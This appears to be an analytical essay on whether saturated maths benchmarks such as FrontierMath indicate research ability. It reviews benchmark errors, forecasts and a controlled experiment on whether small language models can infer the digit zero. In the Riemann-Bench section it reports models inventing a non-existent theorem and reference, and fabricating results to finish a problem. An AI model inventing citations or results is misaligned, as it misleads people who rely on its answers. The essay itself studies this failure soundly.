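Errors in FrontierMath's problems probably distorted the scores more than recall or guessing did. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, pointed out that the first public example problem made no sense as stated, and that apparently nobody had reported this. The problem's author confirmed the mistake. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%.

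The true figure was far higher. 量子位 reports that OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models, and that Epoch then started an independent audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 looked for suspect problems, and mathematicians checked them one by one. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI, the corrected version, released on 12 June, fixed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 147, or 42%. In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems had errors, or 38%.

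A faulty question usually lowers a model's score unfairly. For example, Epoch AI misworded one public problem and later found that several models had been giving the right answer to the question as worded. This is also modest evidence that those models had not memorised the intended answer, since they would have given that instead.

The best scores before and after the revision come from different models, so the rise reflects both the corrections and better training. As a rough estimate, if a third of the old problems had fatal errors and no model could score on them, GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 would be 75% of the sound problems, and its 38% on Tier 4 would be 57%. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% and 88% on the corrected versions. On these assumptions, the corrections account for about two-thirds of the rise on the easier tiers and somewhat over a third of the rise on Tier 4. The true shares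 are smaller if models sometimes scored on faulty problems, for example by working out what the author had meant.

So the old scores were mostly too low, which supports the premise that scores reflect ability. However, a review that begins with language models finds questions where the models disagree with the answer key but tends to miss those where the models and the question's author made the same mistake. Any errors left in version 2 would therefore tend to raise the models' scores.

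*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case on a smaller scale. It presents 100 research-level questions that 49 mathematicians wrote in April and May 2026, mostly during a three-day workshop at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences. After a language-model review flagged 16 possible mistakes, the mathematicians revised 12 questions and removed three. They later corrected four more answers, three of them to the answer that GPT-5.5 Pro had given. Those three cases are hard to explain by recall, because the person who set the question had the answer wrong.

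### Exercises and research

Somebody else chose every benchmark problem, knew that it had a solution, and reduced it to an answer that a program can check, which makes the work easier than research. A mathematician who has made no progress for a month doesn't know whether the statement is false, true but out of reach, or one idea away from a proof. On FrontierMath, an answer is guaranteed to exist, and the instructions give its type. The model must submit something once it has used 660,000 tokens, and it loses nothing by submitting a hunch, for which a researcher couldn't expect credit.

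Defenders of the premise can reply that research contains many steps of this sort. Someone proving a large theorem spends a lot of time on lemmas she has good reason to believe and on calculations that are certain to have an answer. A model that could do any such step would be useful to her even if it never chose a problem. This is a fair reply, but it supports only the smaller claim that the model would be a very good collaborator for someone who already has a plan.

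Kevin Buzzard, who helped to define perfectoid spaces in Lean, recalls that when he arrived in Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal, he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there" (quoted in Today Headline). But he did become a research mathematician, and the medal was decent evidence that he might. His experience is compatible with the saturation argument, which claims only that models are close to research ability. Part of what he lacked was knowledge that takes a student years to acquire, and a language model gets much of that from its training data.

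Garre and colleagues at Surge AI, which had helped create GSM8K five years earlier, built Riemann-Bench (April 2026) to measure the gap between contest mathematics and research. Its 25 private problems come from mathematics professors, graduate students and former IMO medallists with PhDs, who had encountered the problems in their own research and often took weeks to solve them. Two other experts had to solve each problem from scratch before it was included. Each model tried each problem 100 times and could search the web, run programs and use unlimited tokens.

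Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 6%, and GPT-5.2 scored 2%. The same models, or close variants, had near-perfect scores on the AIME and reached gold-medal level on the IMO.

One such problem was to count the algebraic structures of a certain kind that satisfy three conditions. An expert estimated that it would take 40 to 50 hours to solve. The structures are built from Hahn series, which are infinite sums whose exponents can be any real numbers. A model reinterpreted the question in terms of an irrelevant theory of "generalized scales", cited a theorem and a reference that do not exist, and arrived at 2²⁹⁹, which was wrong by many orders of magnitude. Garre and colleagues repeatedly saw models replace the required theory with one that looked similar and invent the results they needed to finish.

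Garre and colleagues conclude that saturated contests show only that models can manage one style of reasoning, which relies on clever insights and elementary tools. The 6% score is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The test has 25 problems, so each problem that a model always solves adds four percentage points to its score. They also revised or dropped problems that were too easy, so the low initial scores were partly a result of the design. All seven models date from March 2026 or earlier.

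The Leipzig questions show how quickly such scores can go out of date. In May, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 100 in a single attempt, and GPT-5.5 led with 44. By late September GPT-6 Astra solved 91, also in one attempt.

| Date in 2026 | Model configurations | Attempts per question | Questions solved by the best model | Questions still unsolved by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 10 | 1 | 44 | 41 |
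| 22 May | 3 | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| 2 June | 2 | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| 28 September | 9 | 1 | 91 | 1 |

Part of the rise came from tools. In the single attempts in May, the models could neither search the web nor run code. In September they could do both, except Gemini 3.8 Flash, which ran no code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions with a code interpreter. Without one, it used up its tokens on repeated web searches and solved 68, which is still well above the 44 the best model solved in May.

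The workshop's rules matter more for the premise than the scores do. Each question had to rest on published work and have a unique answer that a reader could not guess, and the organisers accepted it only if at most three of five current models got it right. They didn't want open problems or questions that depended on unpublished proofs, so the format kept out the questions closest to the contributors' current research, which many of them would have preferred to write about. Stump and colleagues call the questions exercises based on accessible research, and conclude that this way of writing benchmarks has reached its limits for the best models.

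### From solved problems to unsolved ones

An open problem has no answer key to show which attempts are correct, and this matters even for a model that could in principle solve it. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 of the Leipzig questions at least once in 20 attempts, but only 15% of all its attempts were correct, and it solved 19 of those questions no more than three times. Without an answer key, somebody would have to find the correct attempts, which is easy if every attempt comes with a proof in Lean but otherwise means reading all 20.

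Benchmark scores are also an optimistic guide to performance on famous open problems. Mathematicians have already solved the problems in benchmarks, usually with known methods, whereas famous problems remain open because good mathematicians tried the known methods and failed. This concern applies less to obscure open problems, many of which have had little attention.

When the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was still about 18%, two commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about whether benchmark ability carries over to research at all. The sceptic pointed out that grandmaster-level chess may require creativity from people, but computers play it without any. FrontierMath problems might likewise require creativity from mathematicians but not from models. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people often differs from what is hard for computers.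 The sceptic added that language models had scored above 100 on IQ tests for years but still couldn't do most of what people with such scores can do.

The other commenter replied that IQ tests only need to correlate with ability in people, whereas research mathematicians wrote the Tier 4 problems to resemble their own work. Mathematics also suits question-and-answer tests unusually well, because much of it consists of precise questions of the form "prove this", and proving the right thing is already a contribution. The commenter's more general objection was that the sceptic's argument could be used to dismiss any evidence short of the achievement itself, since one can always say that a skill that goes with research ability in people might not go with it in machines.

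The sceptic thought this complaint was just as general, since it would protect any evidence from criticism. The sceptic gave translation as an example of such forecasts going wrong, because models had mastered the basic skills but demand for human translators was still growing. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also predicted in 2016 that AI would automate radiologists' jobs within five years, but the number of radiologists has kept rising.

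These examples are about jobs, which depend on prices, the law and customers' habits as well as on what a model can do. A correct proof is a contribution whether or not anyone hires the model. The chess analogy has a similar weakness, because the saturation argument is about results, and chess computers beat grandmasters even if they lack creativity. The other commenter made nearly the same distinction, between doing research mathematics and doing it the way people do. The analogy is still a good reply to anyone who infers from a high score that models have Galois's kind of imagination, or that they will be good at work unlike the test.

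The commenter who defended FrontierMath also predicted that Tier 4 would be saturated in about five years and that the first "real" contributions would come six to nine years from the time of writing, or one to four years after saturation. The commenter defined real contributions as proofs important enough for credible mid-ranking journals and gave them a probability of about 60%.

Both dates were years too late, and the order was wrong, since the first new results came before saturation. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated less than a year later, in September 2026. Before that, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane on 20 May, and on 19 July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he said Claude Fable 5 had found, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. In May the best single-run score that Epoch had reported on the uncorrected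 Tier 4 was 38%.

So the ability does carry over to open problems, but with a much lower success rate. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6% on Tier 4, solved two of 68 hard open problems, or 3%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model, or about 9%.

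### Whether the trend continues

In October 2025 Epoch AI tried to estimate how much of FrontierMath the models of the time could solve. Some earlier evidence suggested that the share of problems a model solves at least once grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts. If that growth continued indefinitely, enough attempts would solve every problem. Epoch therefore did 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3.

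One run solved 29% of the problems, and the 32 runs together solved 46%. But each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, falling from 5.4 percentage points between one run and two to 1.5 between 16 and 32. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 would stay below 50% however often it tried. As a check, Epoch gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no run had solved, and every attempt failed.

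Epoch then pooled these runs with all its other runs, from several companies' models. Together the models had solved 165 problems, or 57%. Epoch allowed seven more percentage points for further attempts by GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent (the only model in the pool that could search the web) and six for all the others. This gave a ceiling of 70%. Epoch set aside another 10% for faulty problems, which left about 20% of FrontierMath out of reach.

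Eight months later, in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version of the same tiers. This doesn't refute the estimate, which was about the models of 2025, but the corrections suggest a different reading of it. If a third of the 290 problems had errors that made them impossible for any model to solve, they made up about 97 of the 125 problems that no model had solved. The models of 2025 would then have already solved about 85% of the sound problems at least once, and about eight of the ten problems that GPT-5 failed 100 times would have been faulty. The 70% ceiling would mostly have been due to errors in the benchmark.

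Epoch had explained beforehand why this matters. A new model that gains mainly on problems some earlier model had solved at least once has become more reliable, while one that gains on problems no model had ever solved can do something new. Much of the progress on Tiers 1 to 3 may have been in reliability. More of the progress on Tier 4 was on problems no model had solved before, since nearly all of its problems were unsolved at launch.

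Forecasters mostly expected the tests to last much longer. AI World quotes Terence Tao's prediction that the Tier 3 problems would "resist AIs for several years". It also quotes Igor Pak, a mathematician at UCLA, who thought some problems would be solved within five or ten years and others might remain unsolved for the next fifty. Epoch wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. 量子位 notes that people now like to quote that sentence back to Epoch.

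Several forecasts in a row were too cautious, which is some reason to trust the trend, but the trend has depended on how companies train their models. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. So much of the recent pace comes from one change in training method. In the forum exchange, the defender of FrontierMath listed as a possible objection that companies can scale up reinforcement learning by only a few more factors of ten. If they reach that limit, progress would presumably slow until somebody found another method.

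Saturated benchmarks cannot show whether this is happening. In Leipzig, GPT-6 Astra solved 91 questions in September, as many as GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which OpenAI had released in July. The tie could mean that progress had slowed or that the test had no questions left that could distinguish the two models. Results on Epoch's Erdős problems support the second explanation, because Astra solved two and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, although two problems are weak evidence.

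Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, says in an Epoch podcast that even a benchmark that is saturated on the day of its release is useful, because it shows what the models can do. Unless it cheated, a model that saturates a benchmark can generally do tasks like the ones in it, but inferring more than that is risky.

His colleague Tom Adamczewski is more concerned, because it is hard to say which tasks are similar enough. His example is GDPVal, OpenAI's collection of self-contained office tasks. OpenAI presented it as a leading indicator of automation, but he doesn't think the scores fully match what has happened to productivity. He had also misjudged GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are difficult to answer even with a search engine. Had he been told in 2020 that AI would do well on such questions, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy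 than the world saw when models were getting about half of them right. He suspects that it may be inherently difficult to fit long, messy work into a benchmark, so people will keep making this mistake even as benchmarks improve. Burnham replies that people expected more from benchmarks than they should have. He prefers tests whose tasks are worth solving in themselves, such as Epoch's separate collection of unsolved mathematics problems.

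Burnham also looks at Epoch's benchmark of chess puzzles to see how far the ability extends. He would expect a general reasoner that can solve very hard mathematics problems to manage those too, but models have made only halting progress, presumably because the companies care less about chess. He thinks models have shown some real generality, but that it is unclear how much of it comes from companies adding more kinds of task to the training data.

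## The experiment on whether a language model can discover zero

A model that does well at whatever its developers train it on may still do badly at mathematics nobody has trained it on. The main argument against treating saturated benchmarks as a sign of research ability starts from that worry:

1. To extend mathematics in a meaningful way, a model has to form concepts that its training data did not contain.
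2. Language models fail to do this even in about the simplest case, which is getting from the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to zero.
3. The strongest commercial models are similar enough to the models that failed for the failure to carry over.

If all three premises hold, the strongest models are not close to meaningful new mathematics, however high they score. Zeng and colleagues conclude only that anyone hoping for models that contribute new results has much to learn from simple experiments. They don't claim that the strongest models would fail to discover zero. The experiment counts against expecting new mathematics from GPT-6 Astra only if the third premise holds, so anyone who uses it that way has to defend the step from small models to large ones.

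In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, defends the need for new concepts with an example from physics. He starts from a letter in which Albert Einstein described discovery as a cycle, with an intuitive jump from experience to axioms and then logical deduction from the axioms. Zahavy thinks generative AI has mastered statistical patterns and is quickly mastering deduction, but has no mechanism for the jump. He chose general relativity as his example because Einstein had few observations to work from, so compressing the data could not have produced the theory. In mathematics, the claim that new concepts are needed is too strong if it covers every worthwhile result, since Dvir's proof and Elkies's counterexample needed none, but it is much more plausible for contributions like Galois's.

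### Arithmetic without zero

Commercial models can already use zero, so Zeng and colleagues trained models on data they controlled. A program generates arithmetic problems with two, three or four terms, picking a digit from 0 to 9 for each term and a plus or minus sign for each gap, and computes the answers. Problems with a 0 to the left of the equals sign, or an answer of exactly 0, go into the test set. All others are available for training, including those whose answer ends in 0, such as 5+5=10.

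The experiment uses 10,000 training problems, 1,000 test problems, and 1,000 validation problems without zero to check that the model has learned ordinary arithmetic. If the program makes each choice with equal probability, about nine in ten test problems have a 0 on the left, and the rest are like 3−3=0.

Every character is a separate token, so a model writes 10 as a 1 followed by a 0. The symbol 0 therefore already appears in training, where it makes up 2.5% of the tokens that the model has to produce. The model is trained to predict only what follows the equals sign, which is the answer and an end marker. To score a model, the researchers give it the left side of an equation, let it write its most probable token at each step, and check the answer.

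The experiment compared four models. The smallest has 800,000 weights, and the other three have 124 million each, as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The smallest model and one of the larger ones started from random weights. The other two first learned to predict English text from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training corpus.

Zeng and colleagues tried to remove all mathematics from the text used to pretrain one of the two models. They converted numerals below a million into words, so that "100%" became "one hundred percent". They then discarded every document that still contained mathematical symbols or other characters not used in ordinary prose, apart from dates and times in common formats. That left 45.1% of the documents. They pretrained the other model on an unfiltered portion of the same size. Before any arithmetic training, the model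 pretrained on filtered text assigned far lower probabilities to arithmetic problems than the other, which suggests that the filter had worked. Pretraining took about 48 hours on two graphics processors for each model, so other university groups could repeat the experiment.

However, the filter leaves the English words "zero" and "nothing" in the text, and it could also leave a sentence like "two plus two is four". The model trained on the filtered text therefore doesn't know written arithmetic, but it has read many passages about quantities.

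### What three sums ask of the model

In the training problem 5+5=10, the model has to write a 1, then a 0, then the end marker. Here 0 is only a digit that completes a longer number. In training, it can appear only as the last digit of the answers 10, 20, 30, −10 and −20. As an input, the 0 matters only for predicting what comes next, which is always the end marker.

The test problem 3−3=0 has no unfamiliar symbol on the left. It is difficult because the model must write 0 straight after the equals sign, whereas every answer in training begins with a digit from 1 to 9 or a minus sign. Each training step makes the tokens that occurred in that position more probable there and the others less probable, so the model learns that no answer begins with 0.

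The answer to 2+6+0 is an ordinary 8, but the model has to know what 0 contributes to a sum, and no training problem has a 0 to the left of the equals sign. The data would also fit quite well with 0 meaning ten, as it does on an old telephone dial, where 0 comes after 9 and sends ten pulses. A learner who had seen 0 only in 10, 20 and 30 might read it that way and answer 18.

A person with the same 10,000 problems could still find good evidence for zero in them. Since 5−3 is 2, 4−3 is 1 and 2−3 is −1, there is a gap between 1 and −1 where 3−3 should go. Training can also include problems such as 3−3+5=5, because no 0 appears in them. About one in seventeen of the permitted three-term problems begins with two terms that cancel, and together these problems show that 3−3 doesn't change the rest of the sum. The last digits of 10, 11 and 12 suggest that 0 is the symbol that comes before 1. So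 the training data contain most of what a learner needs to discover zero, but nothing in the training procedure rewards a model for combining this evidence.

### No generalisation at test time

Each model trained for 50,000 steps of 64 problems each, or 320 passes through the training set. The researchers trained each model with five random seeds to reduce the effect of chance. Accuracy on the validation problems levelled off, so the models had learned ordinary sums as well as they were going to. Accuracy on problems with zero showed no sign of improving in any of the four models.

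Pretraining helped the models fit the training problems. The model pretrained on unfiltered text fitted them best, followed by the one pretrained on filtered text, the large model without pretraining and the small one. But all the models failed on zero, including the one pretrained on unfiltered text, which must have contained 0 in many of its usual roles. Zeng and colleagues note that this model had learned a different way of splitting text into tokens, which may have kept it from using what it learned in pretraining.

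The wrong answers are more informative than the accuracy. In a run that Zeng and colleagues analysed in detail, when the correct answer was 0 and the model gave another, 59% of the wrong answers were −1 and 12% were 1. So in most of these wrong answers, the model chose the nearest number to 0 that it was used to writing. When 0 was on the left side of the equation, replacing it with 4 accounted for 41% of the errors, 5 for 35% and 3 for 15%. Such a model would typically answer 12 or 13 to 2+6+0. The middle of the range is a sensible guess for an unknown digit, so the model seems not to have known what the symbol stands for.

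Both kinds of error count as failures to generalise to zero. A model that gives −1 for 3−3 seems to have the quantity nearly right but no way of writing it, while a model that reads 0 as 4 has not learned what the symbol means. Either error could occur without the other, and the overall accuracy doesn't distinguish them.

### Learning zero from examples

Zeng and colleagues then included problems with zero in the training set, starting with one and doubling the number up to 1,024. They trained two of the large models this way for 25,000 steps each, the one pretrained on filtered text and the one without pretraining. With 64 examples (0.64% of the training data), the pretrained model got more than 60% of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. The model without pretraining also improved a great deal but consistently needed more examples.

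To measure the difference, the researchers asked how many examples the untrained model would need in order to match the pretrained one. The saving is

1 − N_pretrained / N_matched,

where N_pretrained is the number of examples the pretrained model had and N_matched is the number with which the untrained model would reach the same accuracy. They tested only powers of two, so they had to estimate N_matched between measured points, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the pretrained model scores 60% with 64 examples, and the untrained one scores 50% with 64 and 70% with 128. Sixty is halfway between 50 and 70, and the halfway point between 64 and 128 on a logarithmic scale is √(64 × 128), or about 90.5. The saving is then 1 − 64/90.5, or 29%.

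Averaged over all the numbers of examples and the five seeds, the pretrained model needed 48.5% fewer examples than the untrained model (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 55.9%). The pretrained model was still ahead in most cases when the models were trained to write their answers backwards (51 for 15), which had made sums easier for a larger model in earlier research.

This is the evidence for the claim that language "can scaffold mathematical discovery", which Zeng and colleagues connect with Carey's work on children. The saving seems solid, though the confidence interval is too narrow for a claim about language in general. All five runs started from the same pretrained model, so the interval reflects chance variation in the arithmetic training but not in the pretraining. The average also gives a single example as much weight as 1,024.

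The explanation is more doubtful than the number. Pretraining exposed the model to quantities described in words, but it also adjusted the model's weights for 98,000 steps on a difficult prediction task. Training on any such task may give a better starting point than random weights. Pretraining another model on scrambled text, or on something other than language, would help distinguish these explanations.

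The result is also hard to call discovery, because the model was taught zero through repeated examples. In 25,000 steps it goes through the training set 160 times, so it trains on each of the 64 examples with zero about 160 times. The result does show that the network's design was no obstacle, since a modest amount of teaching gave it a working zero. But nothing led the model to give the symbol that meaning before it was shown examples.

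### Nine is hard too

Zero may be harder for a model than any other missing digit, or models may do badly with any digit they have not practised. To find out, Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment nine times with the model that had read filtered text, leaving out each digit from 1 to 9 in turn. They write in their introduction that models have no trouble generalising to the other digits, but in their results the difficulty varied by digit. Zero, nine and one were the hardest, followed by two, three, seven and eight, and four, five and six were the easiest.

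They suggest that nine is difficult because it is the last digit before a sum carries over into the next column, and that one is difficult because it mostly appears in the tens place of answers. To test the carrying explanation, they repeated the experiment in base 8, where the digits go from 0 to 7 and eight is written 10. The hardest digits were then zero, seven and one. Seven had been only moderately hard in base 10, so much of the difficulty comes from a digit's position at the edge of the range.

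A more general explanation is that the models can interpolate but not extrapolate. A digit such as 5 has neighbours on both sides whose representations the model can use, while a digit at the edge has neighbours on only one side. Zeng and colleagues looked for this pattern in the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. For each missing digit, they counted how many other digits' embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.65 to its own (a cosine similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction). Digits in the middle had more such neighbours than digits at the edges, in both bases. They call this initial evidence, which is fair because it rests on a single threshold.

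Their analysis of errors, again from one run per digit, fits the same explanation:

| Digit left out | What the model most often took it for on the left | Share of left-side errors | What it most often wrote when the digit was the answer | Share of answer errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 41% | −1 | 59% |
| 1 | 3 | 59% | 0 | 35% |
| 2 | 3 | 76% | 3 | 71% |
| 3 | 4 | 70% | 4 | 76% |
| 4 | 5 | 79% | 3 | 65% |
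| 5 | 6 | 80% | 6 | 52% |
| 6 | 5 | 79% | 5 | 65% |
| 7 | 6 | 89% | 8 | 51% |
| 8 | 7 | 88% | 9 | 69% |
| 9 | 6 | 53% | 8 | 66% |

For every digit except 5, the most common misreading on the left is shifted towards the middle. It is off by one for 2 to 8, by two for 1, by three for 9 and by four for 0. On this evidence, zero is the worst case of a general weakness with digits the models have not practised. That makes it harder to say that the models failed because zero is a special concept, since a learner who knows 8 does not need a new concept to reach 9.

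Even for some of the easy digits, accuracy rose during roughly the first 5,000 steps and then fell. Zeng and colleagues think that a model early in training makes small mistakes on all sums, and that these sometimes happened to cancel the mistake of reading, say, 2 as 3. These cancellations disappeared as the model's ordinary arithmetic improved.

The comparison between zero and the other digits is a little unfair to zero, for a reason unrelated to its history. If the researchers leave out 4 by the same rule, answers such as −4 and 14 stay in the training data, because neither is exactly 4. The model can then see 4 by itself after a minus sign, as in 1−5=−4, and learn how large it is. Zero has no negative counterpart, so a model that trains without zero never sees the digit by itself.

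### An unfamiliar symbol or a missing concept

The appendix on larger models shows most clearly that a model can fail this test without lacking the concept of zero. Zeng and colleagues also tried the one-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.2 and Pythia, a family of open models trained on about 300 billion tokens. Both had seen arithmetic, including zero, many times, so the researchers added new tokens to the vocabulary for every digit and sign, gave them random embeddings distributed like the existing ones, and trained the models on the problems without zero. They included these models as a kind of upper bound on what pretraining could achieve. Neither did any better with zero than the small models.

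But Llama 3.2 already had zero, in whatever sense a language model has any concept. It failed to connect the new symbol for 0 with the zero it knew. A person who knows arithmetic and meets ten unfamiliar numerals, nine of them in every kind of sum and the tenth only at the end of longer numbers, would probably guess what the tenth one is, so the result does seem to count against these models. It shows a weakness in applying what they know to unfamiliar notation, though, which is different from being unable to form a new concept.

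Other researchers have separately studied how neural networks handle unfamiliar symbols. In 1998 the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that neural networks do not learn relations between symbols in a way that carries over to new symbols. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) examines this criticism mathematically. In one of its tasks, a network learns to judge whether two symbols are the same by training on pairs such as AA and AB, and is then tested on pairs such as CC and CD.

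They proved that older, fully connected networks never learn to do this for new symbols, however much data they get. Transformers, the design behind nearly all language models, do learn it if the training data are plentiful and varied enough. But when the answer is an unseen symbol, large transformers fail even to copy it from the question. Adding one weight to each attention head (the part of the network that looks up earlier tokens) fixes this. Similarly, a model that has never seen zero has to read the new symbol to solve 2+6+0, but write it to solve 3−3.

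*To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on simple logic. Each problem gave rules such as "if A then B", some facts and a question, and the model wrote out its reasoning step by step. The model had 10 layers and at least 60 million weights. It did well when the letters were familiar but failed when the researchers replaced A and B with names it had never seen. It either ignored the new name or replaced it with a familiar one, much as the arithmetic models replaced 0 with 4.

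Part of the cause is that the model learns never to write tokens that don't occur in training. The other part is that the vectors it uses to score such tokens become nearly identical. Lazić and colleagues proved this for plain gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting weights. Each training step multiplies the distance between the vectors of two unseen tokens by at most

1 − ηλ + ηr²p,

where η is the size of the step and λ is the strength of weight decay, a standard technique that pulls all weights towards zero. The number r limits the size of the network's internal signal, and p is the highest probability that the model still gives to either token on any training example. Once the model has learned that neither token ever occurs, p is tiny, r²p drops below λ, and the factor is below 1. A factor of 0.9999 looks harmless, but over 50,000 steps it reduces the distance to less than 1%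 of what it was. The model can then hardly tell one unseen name from another.

When Lazić and colleagues froze all these vectors at their random starting values, the models could reason with unseen names. Freezing the vectors taught the models no extra logic, so they must have already had the rules, and the unfamiliar symbols had hidden this. The researchers also trained a larger model, the one-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3, on logic problems in which the names were English adjectives, letters, or tokens that Google had reserved and never used. The model reached 90% accuracy in about 500 steps with adjectives or letters, but took about 5,000 with the unused tokens, although the problems were otherwise the same. The result of a test of whether a model can handle an idea may therefore depend heavily on the notation.

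Counting shows the same dependence. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to count how often a given number appears in a list. Models trained on a few numbers failed when the lists contained new ones. They succeeded when the researchers entered each number as a magnitude, or gave it a fixed random vector instead of a learned one.

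None of these remedies would simply give the arithmetic models zero. In a logic problem, and largely in a counting problem, any name will do, so the model only has to tell the names apart. In a sum, the model must also know which number the symbol stands for, and a frozen random vector doesn't provide that information. Feeding in each number as a size would provide it, but only because the researcher would already have placed zero relative to the other numbers. The difficulty with zero is therefore partly about meaning and partly about notation, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Allowing two-digit numbers such as 10 and 20 on the left side would help, because the model would practise reading the symbol but would still have to work out what it means when it stands alone.

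In another setting, transformers recognise an equivalent of zero almost perfectly. A group, in algebra, is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two, such as the hours on a clock under addition. Every group has an identity element, which leaves the others unchanged when combined with them. In ordinary addition this is zero, and on the clock it is 12. For *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on long lists of facts from small groups. The facts always use the same 16 symbols, but the symbols' meanings change between lists, so the letter for the identity in one list may stand for something else in another.

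If a list includes dc = c, the letter d must be the identity, so dp must be p. The model answered 99% of such questions correctly when the list had 50 facts and 100% when it had 100, even though the researchers had removed every fact it could have copied the answer from. One example in the list was enough for this model, while the arithmetic models needed dozens of examples, each repeated many times, to reach 60%.

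But every group in Todd's training data has an identity element, so the model's training included thousands of examples of one, and it only had to identify which letter had that role this time. Together, the two experiments suggest that transformers are good at assigning a known role to a new symbol when they have been trained to do so, but bad at inventing the role, or at least at guessing it without an example. This is consistent with the second premise, though neither experiment shows that a transformer could not learn to invent roles.

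### From small models to the strongest ones

Even if the small models can't form new concepts, the strongest models might be able to. The models in the experiment share little more than a basic design with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. They have far fewer weights and learned from far less text. They also have to answer at once, because the token after the equals sign is the first character of the answer. A model that could show its working might write that 4−3 is 1 and 2−3 is −1, then look for a number in between.

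Zeng and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They cite research in which writing out intermediate steps greatly improved arithmetic, and say it would be interesting to see whether this helps with zero. They also accept that the size of their models, their data and the length of training may all have contributed to the negative result, and they plan to test larger models. Their one-billion-weight models are only a small step in that direction, and with the new tokens they mostly test notation. The commercial models can also run programs, which the experiment's models cannot, but using a program to do the sum would not show whether the model had the concept.

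The experiment also has no human participants, so it doesn't show how well a person would do under comparable conditions. *Math Takes Two* (Cooper and Cooper, 2026) provides a human baseline for a different test, in which two players invent a notation. One player sees a picture of some objects, sometimes arranged in a grid, and sends the other a message of at most eight characters from an eight-symbol alphabet. The other player has to pick the right picture from four. The players first work out their code together, and the later pictures contain new objects and larger quantities.

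Ten pairs of people got 87% right in the final round. The neural networks, which started without any knowledge of language or mathematics, got between 57% and 72%. When both the object and the number were new, people scored 69% and the networks between 23% and 62%. The comparison favors the people, who had known numbers since childhood and whose alphabet included 0, 1, 2 and a plus sign. Cooper and Cooper also excluded every model that had learned from human text, because they want to study how mathematics could arise from nothing. So their test doesn't show what a large language model would do, and it adds nothing to the zero experiment's evidence about the strongest models.

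Willison (2026) reports that by August 2026 an unreleased version of Astra, one of the strongest models, had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on which, according to OpenAI, there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Someone who accepts the argument from zero can say that those solutions recombined known ideas. If larger models also failed to discover zero while similar models kept solving open problems, failing to discover zero would not rule out a good deal of new mathematics. If larger models succeeded, the second premise would no longer be true of language models in general.

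## Other controlled tests of reasoning beyond the training data

The models that failed to discover zero were small, and zero is a single concept. Other researchers have tested larger models, including some of the best commercial models of the time, on problems that go beyond a model's training in different ways. Most of these results date from 2025, and companies have since replaced many of the models.

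### Longer problems, combined skills and new methods

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) based their *OMEGA* test on Boden's three kinds of creativity. They wrote 40 problem templates, from which a program generates questions of any difficulty and their answers.

Exploratory problems are harder versions of a familiar type. A model might train on counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon, and then be tested on a 12-sided figure. Compositional problems combine two skills that the model has trained on separately. For example, it trains on finding greatest common divisors of whole numbers and on solving polynomial equations, and is then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

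In a transformative problem, the method practised in training becomes impractically long. One training question asks how many five-letter words one can make from three c's, two a's and two t's. The usual method is to split the words into cases by how often each letter appears. The test question asks for the number of words of length n, given n − 1 copies of each of three letters. The number of cases now grows with n. A shorter method is to start with the 3ⁿ words of length n that three letters can make. Having only n − 1 copies of each letter rules out just the three words that repeat a single letter throughout, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

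Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with seven billion weights, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each test. Dziri (2025), a member of the team, reports in a summary for the research institute Ai2 that accuracy on exploratory problems rose by an average of 38 percentage points when the problems were like those in training and 19 points when they were harder. The gains varied by subject. On logic puzzles the model started at 30% and gained 53 points on the harder versions, while in geometry it started below 15% and gained only 8 points. After training on the four easiest levels of greatest-common-divisor problems, its accuracy on the fifth level was still 3%.

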